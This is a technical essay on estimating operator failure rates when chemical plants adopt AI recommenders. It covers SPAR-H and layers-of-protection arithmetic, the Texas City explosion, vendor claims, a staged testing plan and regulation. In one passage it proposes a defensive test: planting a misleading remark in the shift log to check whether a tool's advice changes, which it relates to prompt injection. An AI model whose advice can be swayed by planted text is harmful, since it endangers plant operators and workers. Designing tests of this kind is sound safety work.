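The operator of the hypothetical reactor has seven minutes to respond to the high-temperature alarm and needs 5.5. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) treats a small margin like this as normal, so the multiplier for time is 1. If nothing else is unusual, the chance of failure is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, or 1.1 per cent.

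In a flood, three other alarms at thirty seconds each use up the 90 seconds to spare. The time is now barely adequate, which multiplies the diagnosis figure by 10. One analyst might stop there. Another might also count high stress (×2) and a highly complex situation (×5), for a combined multiplier of 100. This would make failure certain, so the second analyst applies a correction that keeps the probability below 1:

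0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × (100 − 1) + 1) = 0.50

| | Calm | Flood, first analyst | Flood, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time (diagnosis only) | ×1 | ×10 | ×10 |
| Stress | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Complexity | ×1 | ×1 | ×5 |
| Diagnosis fails | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Action fails | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Either fails | 1.1% | 10% | 51% |

Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same influence twice. The first analyst is right if the operator is under stress only because time is short, but if the alarms also contradict each other, the second has a good case for counting complexity. The fivefold difference between their results comes entirely from this judgement.

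Small differences in time can change the estimate even more. With two extra alarms instead of three, the operator still has thirty seconds to spare and the estimate could stay at about 1 per cent, but with four there is too little time and SPAR-H sets the chance of failure at 100 per cent. Whaley and colleagues therefore advise against relying on very precise time estimates.

### Where the multipliers come from

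*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of the multipliers to THERP, a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. The developers of SPAR-H used expert judgement to match each level of a factor to the most similar task in the handbook. Where they found no match, they estimated a value.

The starting figure of 0.01 is THERP's estimate of the chance that a control-room diagnosis fails when 30 minutes are available. THERP's table gives 0.1 for 20 minutes and 1.0 for the first minute. The reactor operator has seven minutes, so the table would put the chance of failure between 0.1 and 1.0. SPAR-H's figure is 0.01 because the method compares the time available with the time the task needs. Even the calm estimate could therefore be at least ten times too low.

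The complexity multipliers come from THERP's figures for simultaneous alarms. Three alarms count as normal, four as moderately complex and six as highly complex. The scale therefore offers little guidance for a flood like the 275 alarms at Milford Haven.

Some SPAR-H multipliers have changed a great deal. The THERP passage that SPAR-H's developers first used suggested that people perform about twice as badly without a written procedure. For such tasks, the 1995 version of SPAR-H used a multiplier of 10, and the 2005 version uses 50, which matches a different THERP entry.

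SPAR-H has no factor for decision support. An analyst could treat a good recommender like a well-designed display or a diagnostic procedure, either of which halves the chance of a failed diagnosis. The analyst could instead decide that the recommender makes the diagnosis obvious, which divides the chance by ten. The developers set most of these multipliers for favourable conditions by expert judgement, and none comes from a test of a recommender.

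Wrong advice would best fit the category for missing or misleading information, which has a multiplier of 50. In calm operation, that would raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1 to 50 per cent. The multiplier comes from THERP's figure for manual controls that work the opposite way from what people expect, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of misleading software.

Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply. Researchers are still working on this. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examines what happens when the factors are correlated. The US nuclear regulator also paid PNNL, a national laboratory, to review the basis of the formula in a newer method.

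Measured failure rates would be better, but few exist for recommenders. Amazu and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to data from the formaldehyde-plant experiment. It estimated that an operator's chance of failing after the loss of the nitrogen supply was 14 per cent without the recommender and 9 per cent with it. The difference is about one person in a group of 21, and the network showed no benefit in the flood. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the recommender reduced failures.

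### The credit for an alarm response

Chemical plants often use a simpler figure. In a layers-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an upset will start and multiply that by each protective layer's chance of failing. Suppose the reactor loses cooling once in ten years, the operator's response fails one time in ten, and the safety shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

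The typical figure for an alarm response is one failure in ten demands, according to CEP (2017), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and plants usually don't claim a lower rate. The figure applies when the action is simple and well documented and the operator has clear, reliable signs that it is needed. It must cover failures of the sensor and the alarm system as well as human error.

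A poor alarm system can easily raise the operator's failure rate towards 50 per cent, and the operator's response then no longer counts as a protective layer. In the example above, an accident would then happen once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. According to CEP, operators may stop relying on an alarm system when as few as a quarter of its alarms are false.

With the SPAR-H estimates of 1.1 per cent in calm operation and 51 per cent in an alarm flood, the operator's average failure rate reaches the one-in-ten limit if about 18 per cent of required responses fall in a flood. The real share could be higher, because many alarms matter most during major upsets. Decision support could be valuable if it keeps the failure rate within that limit, even though the plant would claim no extra credit for it.

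The operator can also cause an upset. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that an analysis may treat an operator's action as the initiating event as well as a layer of protection. If following the recommender's bad advice in normal operation caused the reactor to lose cooling once every five years, upsets would triple from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The recommender would then have to cut the failure rate of the operator's response by two thirds to keep the frequency of unhandled upsets the same.

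### Why shared sensors are not independent protection

It is tempting to count the alarm and the recommender as two layers. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the other, both would fail only one time in a hundred. But suppose they use the same sensor, which fails on 5 per cent of demands. To fail 10 per cent of the time overall, each must also fail in about 5.3 per cent of the cases where the sensor works. The chance that both fail is then:

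0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 = 0.053

That is about 5 per cent, or five times the figure for independent layers. This estimate is still optimistic, because the same operator has to respond to both.

SPAR-H has a similar rule for human errors. Whaley and colleagues explain that two errors are likely to be linked if the same plant readings led to the same wrong idea of what is happening. New information can break the link only if it is enough to correct that idea. A recommender that interprets the same reading that triggered the alarm gives the operator no such information.

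On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed people in and around nearby trailers. Workers restarting a unit after a month of maintenance had overfilled a 52-metre-tall distillation tower. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. One high-level alarm used this transmitter and was set at 2.3 metres. A separate switch was supposed to trigger a second alarm at 2.4 metres.

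An investigator told EHS Today, a safety magazine, that the first alarm sounded at 3:05 that morning. Staff ignored it because they routinely filled the tower above the alarm level during start-up, according to *Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020). The second alarm never sounded. The transmitter was also not calibrated for the liquid in the tower, and showed 2.7 metres when the true level was 4 metres.

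The day shift started feeding the tower again at 9:52 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, and liquid flowed in for more than three hours without draining. The level transmitter was fully submerged, yet its reading was falling back towards normal. The tower had no other level indication and no automatic device to stop the filling.

A recommender that relied on the transmitter would have received the same falling level reading, and might have advised keeping the outlet closed. Software that compared inflow with outflow could have detected that the tower was filling, provided the flow meters were working. *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports BP's account that the feed rate was 20,000 barrels a day and that outflow began at 1:00 p.m. If the rate was steady, about 415 cubic metres would have entered by then, or 70 per cent of the tower's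 volume. CSB criticised the control-room display for not making the imbalance between inflow and outflow clear enough.

Separate equipment helps only if someone makes sure it works. The switch for the second alarm was independent of the transmitter but still failed. Supervisors also started the unit despite earlier reports that the level transmitter was faulty, and the operators were probably exhausted after at least 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts. Better software would not have fixed these problems.

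### How accurate advice has to be

Suppose an operator fails with probability *q* without advice, *c* with correct advice and *w* with wrong advice. If a share *a* of the advice is correct, the chance of failure with advice is *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*. The advice helps if this is less than *q*:

*w* − *a*(*w* − *c*) < *q*

*a* > (*w* − *q*) / (*w* − *c*)

The next table shows the accuracy at which advice neither raises nor lowers the chance of failure, for two values of *w*. The numbers are illustrative, with operators failing 2 per cent of the time when the advice is correct (*c* = 0.02).

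| Failure without advice (*q*) | Break-even accuracy if *w* = 0.6 | Break-even accuracy if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 10% | 86% | 91% |
| 20% | 69% | 80% |
| 50% | 17% | 45% |

At *q* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.6, advice could be wrong more than four times in five without raising the operator's overall chance of failing, because an operator given wrong advice fails only slightly more often than one given none. In a real alarm flood, *w* might be closer to 0.9, because an operator who starts with the wrong action has little time to recover.

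In calm operation, the SPAR-H estimate for *q* was 1.1 per cent. This is already lower than *c*, so the advice would not be worthwhile at any level of accuracy unless correct advice reduced failures below 1.1 per cent. With 90 per cent accuracy and *w* = 0.6, the operator would fail 7.8 per cent of the time. This is about seven times the rate in calm operation without advice, but slightly below the first analyst's estimate of 10 per cent for a flood and far below the second's 51 per cent.

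The formula roughly matches the results of Manzey and colleagues' laboratory experiment with a diagnostic aid, where *q* was about 0.09 and *w* about 0.43. If people made almost no mistakes when the aid was right, the break-even accuracy was about 79 per cent. The aid was right 95 per cent of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of about 2 per cent with the aid, which is what the researchers found.

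### When software and people make the same mistakes

Overall accuracy can be misleading if some faults are much harder than others. Suppose a plant has 1,000 upsets, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are deceptive, for example because a level sensor has stuck. These numbers are again illustrative, and on average they give the earlier values of *q* = 0.1, *c* = 0.02 and *w* = 0.6.

| Chance that the operator fails | Ordinary fault | Deceptive fault |
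|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 4% | 64% |
| With correct advice | 1% | 11% |
| With wrong advice | 56% | 96% |

Two recommenders are both right 90 per cent of the time. One makes its mistakes evenly across ordinary and deceptive faults, while the other is right about every ordinary fault and wrong about every deceptive one.

| Expected failures in 1,000 upsets | Ordinary faults | Deceptive faults | Total |
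|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Mistakes spread evenly | 58.5 | 19.5 | 78 |
| Mistakes only on deceptive faults | 9 | 96 | 105 |

The two recommenders are equally accurate, but the first prevents 22 failures and the second adds five. The second increases failures on deceptive faults by half, so if those faults are also the most dangerous, the total understates the harm it does.

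The break-even accuracy also differs between the two kinds of fault. It is 95 per cent for ordinary faults, which operators usually handle well alone, but only 38 per cent for deceptive ones. The most useful recommender might therefore advise only on deceptive faults. It would need evidence that the operator's usual displays do not show, such as a comparison of flows when the level sensor has stuck.

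### Predicting which operators will fail

A plant could also try to detect when an operator is struggling and offer help only then. Control systems already log alarms, acknowledgements, opened displays and control changes, so detection would not require eye trackers or heart-rate monitors. Two research groups that shared many members tested the idea on data from the formaldehyde-plant experiment.

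Amazu and colleagues trained a Bayesian network to classify each run as a success or failure. They split the runs at random into a training set and a test set 1,000 times and averaged the results. The network classified 89.5 per cent of runs correctly. It identified 78 per cent of the failures, and 84 per cent of the runs it labelled as failures were failures. A logistic regression classified 86 per cent of runs correctly.

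These figures are less impressive than they look, because always predicting success would have been right in about 72 per cent of the test runs. A better simple rule, which uses no information about the operator, is to predict failure in the alarm flood and success in the other two scenarios. The network's estimates of success in each scenario imply that this rule would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

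The network also used information that would not be available in time to warn the operator. Its best predictor was the total number of alarms in the run, which is known only when the run is over. Failure in the flood meant reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm, so every failed run had at least one extra alarm. Another input was how long the operator kept the temperature stable, which is almost a direct measure of success. The results show that logs can help separate failed runs from successful ones afterwards, but not that they can be used to predict a failure in progress.

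The time people took to first switch to manual control did not help predict failure, so a faster first reaction may be a poor guide to whether the operator will succeed. Some of the recommender's clearest benefits were on this measure.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, came closer to a live warning. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run moves between a few unseen states. Theirs had three, and it estimated the current one every second from plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions. One state appeared only in runs that ended in failure, and in the examples it appeared well before the failure. They report 95.8 per cent accuracy in the flood.

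However, the researchers do not describe testing the model on people it had not been trained on. They also identified the "failure" state by checking which participants had failed, so the model may partly have learned the quirks of this group. Because it received the plant's readings, it may mostly have detected that the reactor was overheating, rather than that the operator was struggling. A fair test would compare it with a simple warning based on the reactor temperature.

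Real operators would fail much less often than the participants in the experiment, so most of the network's warnings would be false. If operators failed in 1 per cent of alarm responses and the network performed as well as it did in the tests, only 12 per cent of its warnings would be correct. The network could also misclassify experienced operators, since one who opens few displays may be lost or may already know the answer.

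The logs may also be hard to use. Amazu and colleagues note that plants rarely analyse their records of manual actions, and that an earlier project at a gas company struggled to extract useful measures of behaviour from them. It would be easier to start with a training simulator, which can record every action and produce enough failures to learn from. Researchers could train the model on some operators and test it on others, using only data logged up to a few minutes into each upset.

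If such a model worked, plant managers would still have to decide who receives the warning. Abbas and colleagues suggest sending it to the supervisor, which would spare a busy operator another message, but they caution that disclosing an operator's state raises ethical questions. They also suggest that when the software predicts a failure, it could offer to take over with the operator's approval. But an operator who has misunderstood the upset may struggle to judge that offer, especially if the software relies on the same faulty sensor.

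## What should a plant check before operators rely on AI advice?

Whether AI advice reduces failures depends on how often the tool is wrong, which faults it gets wrong, and what operators do when it is wrong. Each plant has to measure these things for itself, because the companies that sold or installed such tools in 2026 mostly announced gains in money, output and early warning. Plants can do much of this testing before operators see any advice.

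### What is in use in 2026

Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June. This addition to its control system detects developing problems, recommends responses and makes some decisions automatically. Honeywell demonstrated it in live operation at the petrochemical company Borouge's site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. ControlRooms, a Texas company, sells a system that detects problems and recommends responses but, according to the company, does not act. According to its September press release on Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, one AI agent looks for unusual patterns, another suggests remedies, and two more record operators' notes and write summaries for the next shift.

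Borouge, the operating company, reports in the January announcement *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) that the Ruwais trial built on tests in 2025 and took place in a live production environment.

| System | What it does | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experion Cognition, several pilots | Detects, recommends, acts | Predictions 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents, on average | Honeywell, the seller |
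| The trial at Ruwais | Described as autonomous operation | "Potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs | Borouge, the user |
| ControlRooms | Detects, recommends | In use at over 30 plants, worth "tens of millions of dollars" | ControlRooms, the seller |

Borouge also says the technology improves process safety, but gives no figure for it. Its later target for AI across the company is financial too, at $100 million in value by 2027, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026).

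The early warnings are the result most relevant to operators. The hypothetical reactor warms by 1.5 °C a minute after its cooling pump fails, and a warning five minutes before the alarm would increase the operator's spare time from 90 seconds to six and a half minutes. But the reactor would be at 187.5 °C when that warning came, which is within its ordinary temperature swings, so the software would need other evidence, such as the cooling-water flow. A warning ten minutes before the alarm would have to come at the moment the pump failed. An average lead time also leaves out alarms the software failed to predict and warnings that no alarm followed, and Honeywell reports neither number.

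None of these announcements includes figures for wrong recommendations, operator overrides, near misses or accidents. Companies have little reason to publish such figures in a press release, so their absence is not evidence of a clean record. Some industry accounts are less favourable. Dow, for example, had mixed results with an AI adviser. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), panellists from two technology suppliers described North American companies as more cautious than those in the Middle East, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them.

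A buyer can ask the vendor for the missing information. The most useful document would be a list of every time the tool gave harmful advice at another plant, with the cause and the correction. A vendor without such a list probably has no way to find out when its tool is wrong.

### Why a clean accident record proves little

Suppose serious accidents happen at a constant rate of *r* per unit-year, where a unit-year is one process unit running for one year. The chance of no accidents in *n* unit-years is exp(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

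exp(−*rn*) = 0.05

*r* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance.

| Unit-years without an accident | Rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | More than one in 10 years |
| 100 | More than one in 33 years |
| 1,000 | More than one in 333 years |
| 30,000 | More than one in 10,000 years |

ControlRooms does not state how long its system has run at each plant. If all 30 plants had used it for a year without an accident, and each counted as one unit, that record would rule out only rates above one accident in ten years. The earlier layers-of-protection example had an accident frequency of once in 10,000 years. The 30 plants would have to run for 1,000 years to support a figure that low from accident records alone.

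A clean record also can't show whether a tool has made things worse. Suppose a unit normally has a serious accident once in 1,000 years and bad advice doubles the rate. The chance of getting through 100 unit-years without an accident would fall from 90 per cent to 82 per cent, so most plants would still have a clean record.

The calculation assumes that companies report every accident and that the tool stays the same. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the earlier years provide little evidence about the new one. Years in which operators ignored the advice should not count.

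Plants can learn faster from events that happen more often. If a unit trips twice a year on average, 30 unit-years should bring about 60 trips. If the tool made no difference, the chance of seeing 45 or fewer would be only about 3 per cent. The plant should compare units with and without the tool over the same period, because better maintenance could also reduce trips. Even then, fewer trips do not always mean a safer plant. If the advice encouraged staff to keep a unit running when they should shut it down, as staff did at Milford Haven, it would reduce trips while making an explosion more likely.

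### Seven stages before general use

The following sequence applies the experimental findings on wrong advice and false warnings to a plant that is considering a recommender. It does not come from a law or standard. The thresholds are illustrative, and a plant should set its own before the tests begin, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results.

| Stage | Pass condition | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
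| Define the permitted advice | The software blocks all of 300 attempts to obtain advice outside the list | A permitted action could weaken a protective layer |
| Replay past upsets | No harmful advice in 59 upsets that the developers have not seen, and more correct answers than a simple rule | Any harmful recommendation |
| Run silently beside operators | At most one false warning a week over three months | Advice regularly arrives too late to use |
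| Test on a simulator with wrong advice | Fewer failures with the tool than without it, and at most 1 operator in 20 follows the first wrong recommendation | Operators cannot control the plant when the tool is switched off |
| Start limited use | No harmful advice in the first 60 recommendations, and no rise in workload | An operator carries out a harmful recommendation |
| Log acceptances and overrides | Operators reject at least four in five wrong recommendations | They accept wrong advice about as often as right advice |
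| Retest after changes | The new version passes every earlier test and some new ones | The vendor changes the model without notice |

### Tests that operators do not see

The list of permitted advice should name the faults the tool may advise on, the actions it may suggest and the operating states in which it may give advice. For the reactor, the list might allow the tool to suggest starting the standby pump or cutting the feed by up to a fifth. It would exclude advice to bypass a trip, suppress an alarm or delay a shutdown. For each permitted action, the team should name a reading the operator can check the advice against, preferably from a sensor the tool does not use.

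This exercise may show that a fixed rule would be enough, for example if the only useful advice is to start the standby pump. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similarly advises companies to first consider whether an established method meets the need. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, including a plant's control system.

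In a replay, engineers feed the tool the recorded readings and alarms from a past upset, including the faulty ones, in the order they arrived. Process engineers write down beforehand which responses would have been acceptable and which harmful. The developers must not have used that upset to build or adjust the tool; otherwise it may reproduce answers it has already been given.

The number 59 comes from the same kind of calculation as the accident rates. If 5 per cent of the tool's recommendations were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 59 upsets would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A team that decides in advance to tolerate one harmful recommendation needs 93 upsets to support the same limit. Most plants have fewer good records than that, so they may have to add upsets from similar units or a simulator. They should report these results separately, because a simulated upset may be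 easier to diagnose than a real one.

The set should include sensor failures and other misleading faults, and the team should score these separately. The team can replay one upset with a misleading remark added to the shift log to see whether the recommended action changes. This test matters most for tools that read operators' notes, as the ControlRooms system does. CISA's list of risks also includes prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an AI system treats as an instruction.

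A replay can test only the tool's early advice. Once the tool recommends something different from what the operator did, the recorded readings no longer show how the plant would have responded, so testing later advice requires a simulator.

Next, the tool runs on live data without operators seeing its output. This reveals problems that often don't show up in recordings, such as missing signals, slow connections and unusual maintenance work, and gives a realistic count of false warnings. CISA's fictional example of a purchasing assessment requires erroneous alarms to be "rare", but the plant has to turn this into a number. One false warning a week is a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent in the earlier example with ten-minute periods.

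Three months is long enough to count false warnings but probably too short to test advice on serious upsets. A unit that averages two serious upsets a year has a 61 per cent chance of having none in three months. ControlRooms advertises that its system can deliver value within 28 days, and the same unit has an 86 per cent chance of having no serious upset in that time.

The engineers need a rule that if the silent tool appears to detect a real danger, they tell the operator at once and record that they did so, even though this spoils the comparison for that event.

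### Giving operators wrong advice on purpose

The simulator test should use the plant's own operators and displays. Each operator should handle some upsets with the tool and some without, in random order. Most of the advice should be right, as in normal use, but one recommendation should be wrong. In other upsets, the advice should come late or not at all.

An operator's response to the first wrong recommendation is the most informative, because people become more careful after they have seen a tool fail. Each operator can provide only one such observation. In the laboratory experiment with a diagnostic aid, 18 of 42 people followed the first wrong diagnosis. If only 1 of 20 operators does so at the plant, that is a much smaller share, but the true share could still be as high as 22 per cent. A plant with eight operators cannot show much by this test alone, even if all eight reject the wrong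 advice.

Researchers should also record why operators followed the wrong advice. If operators never opened the reading that contradicted it, the display could show that reading next to the recommendation. If they opened it and still missed the contradiction, more training on the same display may not help, and the plant should consider removing that kind of advice from the list.

In at least one practice upset, the instructor should switch the tool off halfway through. CISA recommends a failsafe that returns any AI-supported process to conventional automation or manual control. The software part is easy to demonstrate, but the failsafe will work only if operators can still do the job without the tool. CISA suggests training them to check AI output against other sensors and even their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

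### Limited use and what to log

*5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026), an article in the magazine EHS Today, recommends starting with a clearly defined task, an accountable owner and a limited pilot, and expanding only after the team has evaluated the results. A plant could begin with one unit and a few common faults that develop slowly. At one recommendation a day, the pilot would produce 60 in about two months. These would mostly concern minor problems, so the pilot adds to the simulator results for serious upsets but cannot replace them.

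Staffing should stay the same during the pilot. Honeywell presents broader responsibilities for each operator as a benefit of its system. But if an operator takes on another unit while starting to use the tool, the simulator results no longer apply, because that operator has less time to check the advice. Returning to manual control would also be hard if the tool failed.

For every recommendation, the plant should log the time, the software version, the readings the tool received and the advice it gave. The log should also show whether the operator accepted, changed, rejected or overlooked the advice, and how the process behaved afterwards. An engineer who does not know the operator's choice should then judge whether the advice was right.

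When operators accept most of an AI tool's advice, it can mean that the advice is good or that they have stopped checking it. The invented figures below show two plants with the same overall acceptance rate.

| Recommendations | Accepted at plant A | Accepted at plant B |
|---|---|---|
| 180 right | 171 (95%) | 162 (90%) |
| 20 wrong | 9 (45%) | 18 (90%) |
| All 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |

Operators at plant A reject more than half of the wrong recommendations. Operators at plant B accept right and wrong recommendations equally often, so their approval provides almost no protection. Neither group meets the condition of rejecting four in five wrong recommendations, but plant B should stop using the tool until it finds out why its operators accept wrong advice as often as right advice.

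Managers should not use the log to discipline operators for overrides. Operators who expect to be blamed for rejecting advice will accept more of it, so the log will show fewer overrides even though operators are providing less protection against bad advice.

### Retesting after a change

A recommender can become less accurate even if nobody modifies it. CISA calls this model drift and says it can happen when the production process changes and the model receives data unlike its training data. A plant should therefore retest the affected advice whenever it changes a catalyst or feedstock, replaces a sensor or revises an alarm limit.

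The plant should keep all its replay cases and rerun them after any change to the model, its instructions or the information it receives, before operators see the new version. In Alhazmi's simulation, adding one number to the summary greatly improved a language model's control, and a similarly small edit could have the opposite effect.

Checking an AI tool is difficult if it changes continuously. ControlRooms advertises that every alert, voice note and operator interaction makes its agents smarter. A plant should ask whether this changes the model itself or only adds to the notes it can search, and whether the vendor can freeze a tested version. CISA advises buyers to get contract terms that require the vendor to describe its AI features and let the operating company switch some of them off. It also recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

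### Safety laws that already cover changes

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety management standard applies to plants that hold more than set quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. It requires a written procedure for changes to, among other things, process technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the plant must consider the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, which operating procedures need revision, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts. The Environmental Protection Agency has nearly identical requirements for many of the same plants.

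Neither rule mentions AI. A silent trial with a read-only connection may not count as a change to the process, but the new connection still needs a security review. Once operators use the advice during upsets, the plant would struggle to argue that its technology and procedures haven't changed. OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. A new version of a language model will rarely qualify, because nobody can specify its behaviour as precisely as a pump's.

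In the European Union, the Seveso III Directive applies, through each country's national law, to sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. It requires a site's safety management system to address planned modifications and, by name, alarm management. Before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operating company must review its safety documents and inform the authority of the updates. The directive does not mention AI either, so whether adding a recommender counts as such a modification depends on what it may advise and which hazards the plant relies on the operator's response to control.

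Shah likewise recommends that companies treat the introduction of AI as a change, assess its hazards and consult the affected workers before and after launch. This is good advice for plants that these laws do not cover.

### Is the tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

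A system can be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, but a gas terminal that supplies a public network might be covered.

An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, or is itself such a product. The law must also require an outside body to assess the product, although some laws let manufacturers avoid this assessment by following official standards.

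*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" do not count. A system that recommends responses to plant upsets therefore does not qualify for this exemption merely because an operator makes the final decision. The regulation's introduction lists user assistance without the "non-safety related" qualification, which is more favorable to vendors, but the binding wording is in the article.

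The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give some examples. The draft is not binding and predates the July amendment. The table applies the rules to tools that a chemical plant might use.

| Tool | Probably high-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Advises on product quality only | No | Its failure would not endanger anyone |
| Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, as part of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | Yes | The draft gives nearly the same example of a safety component |
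| Recommends actions to prevent overpressure, as part of the same equipment | Quite possibly | Its purpose is to reduce a safety risk, even though the operator acts |
| Gives general advice across a whole chemical plant | Unclear | It may not be a component of any single regulated product |

Under the Commission's draft, a vendor's promotional material is part of the evidence of a system's intended purpose. Honeywell advertises "safer operations" and ControlRooms describes its system as protecting people. Such claims will make it harder for a vendor to argue later that its tool has no safety purpose.

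The Commission draws a fine line between high-risk AI tools and others. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* classes a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions on shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not one that warns electricity grid operators of a likely outage. One reason given for excluding the warning tool is that a false warning does not itself create an outage. This overlooks that an operator could cause one by acting on the warning, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that some would.

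Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date generally becomes subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, the July regulation removed machinery, which could include a compressor, from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and left the matter to machinery law.

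Companies that provide or use AI, including recommenders of every risk level, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's training and the setting in which they use it. The July regulation clarifies that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A plant could sensibly meet this duty by having operators practise handling wrong advice on a simulator.

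### Standards and government advice

Functional safety standards cover equipment that must work when a dangerous condition arises. IEC 61511 covers safety shutdown systems in the process industries, and IEC 61508 is the general standard behind it. The standards are not laws, but regulators and contracting parties often treat them as the accepted way to meet legal duties. An AI tool that only reads data and advises operators can stay outside the safety shutdown system. If a plant gave the tool control over a safety function, it would have to meet functional safety requirements for design, testing and later modification.

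The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software, except at the lowest of its four integrity levels, where it makes no recommendation either way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes how developers might use AI in safety functions, but it contains no requirements for a product to meet.

CISA's guide, which is also advisory, recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Honeywell's system would need particular care under the first recommendation because it makes some decisions automatically. A system that only recommends actions appears to satisfy both, because the operator decides. In practice, this depends on whether operators reject wrong advice, which the simulator test and the log are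 meant to measure. At plant B, operators accepted 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so the software was in effect making most of the decisions.
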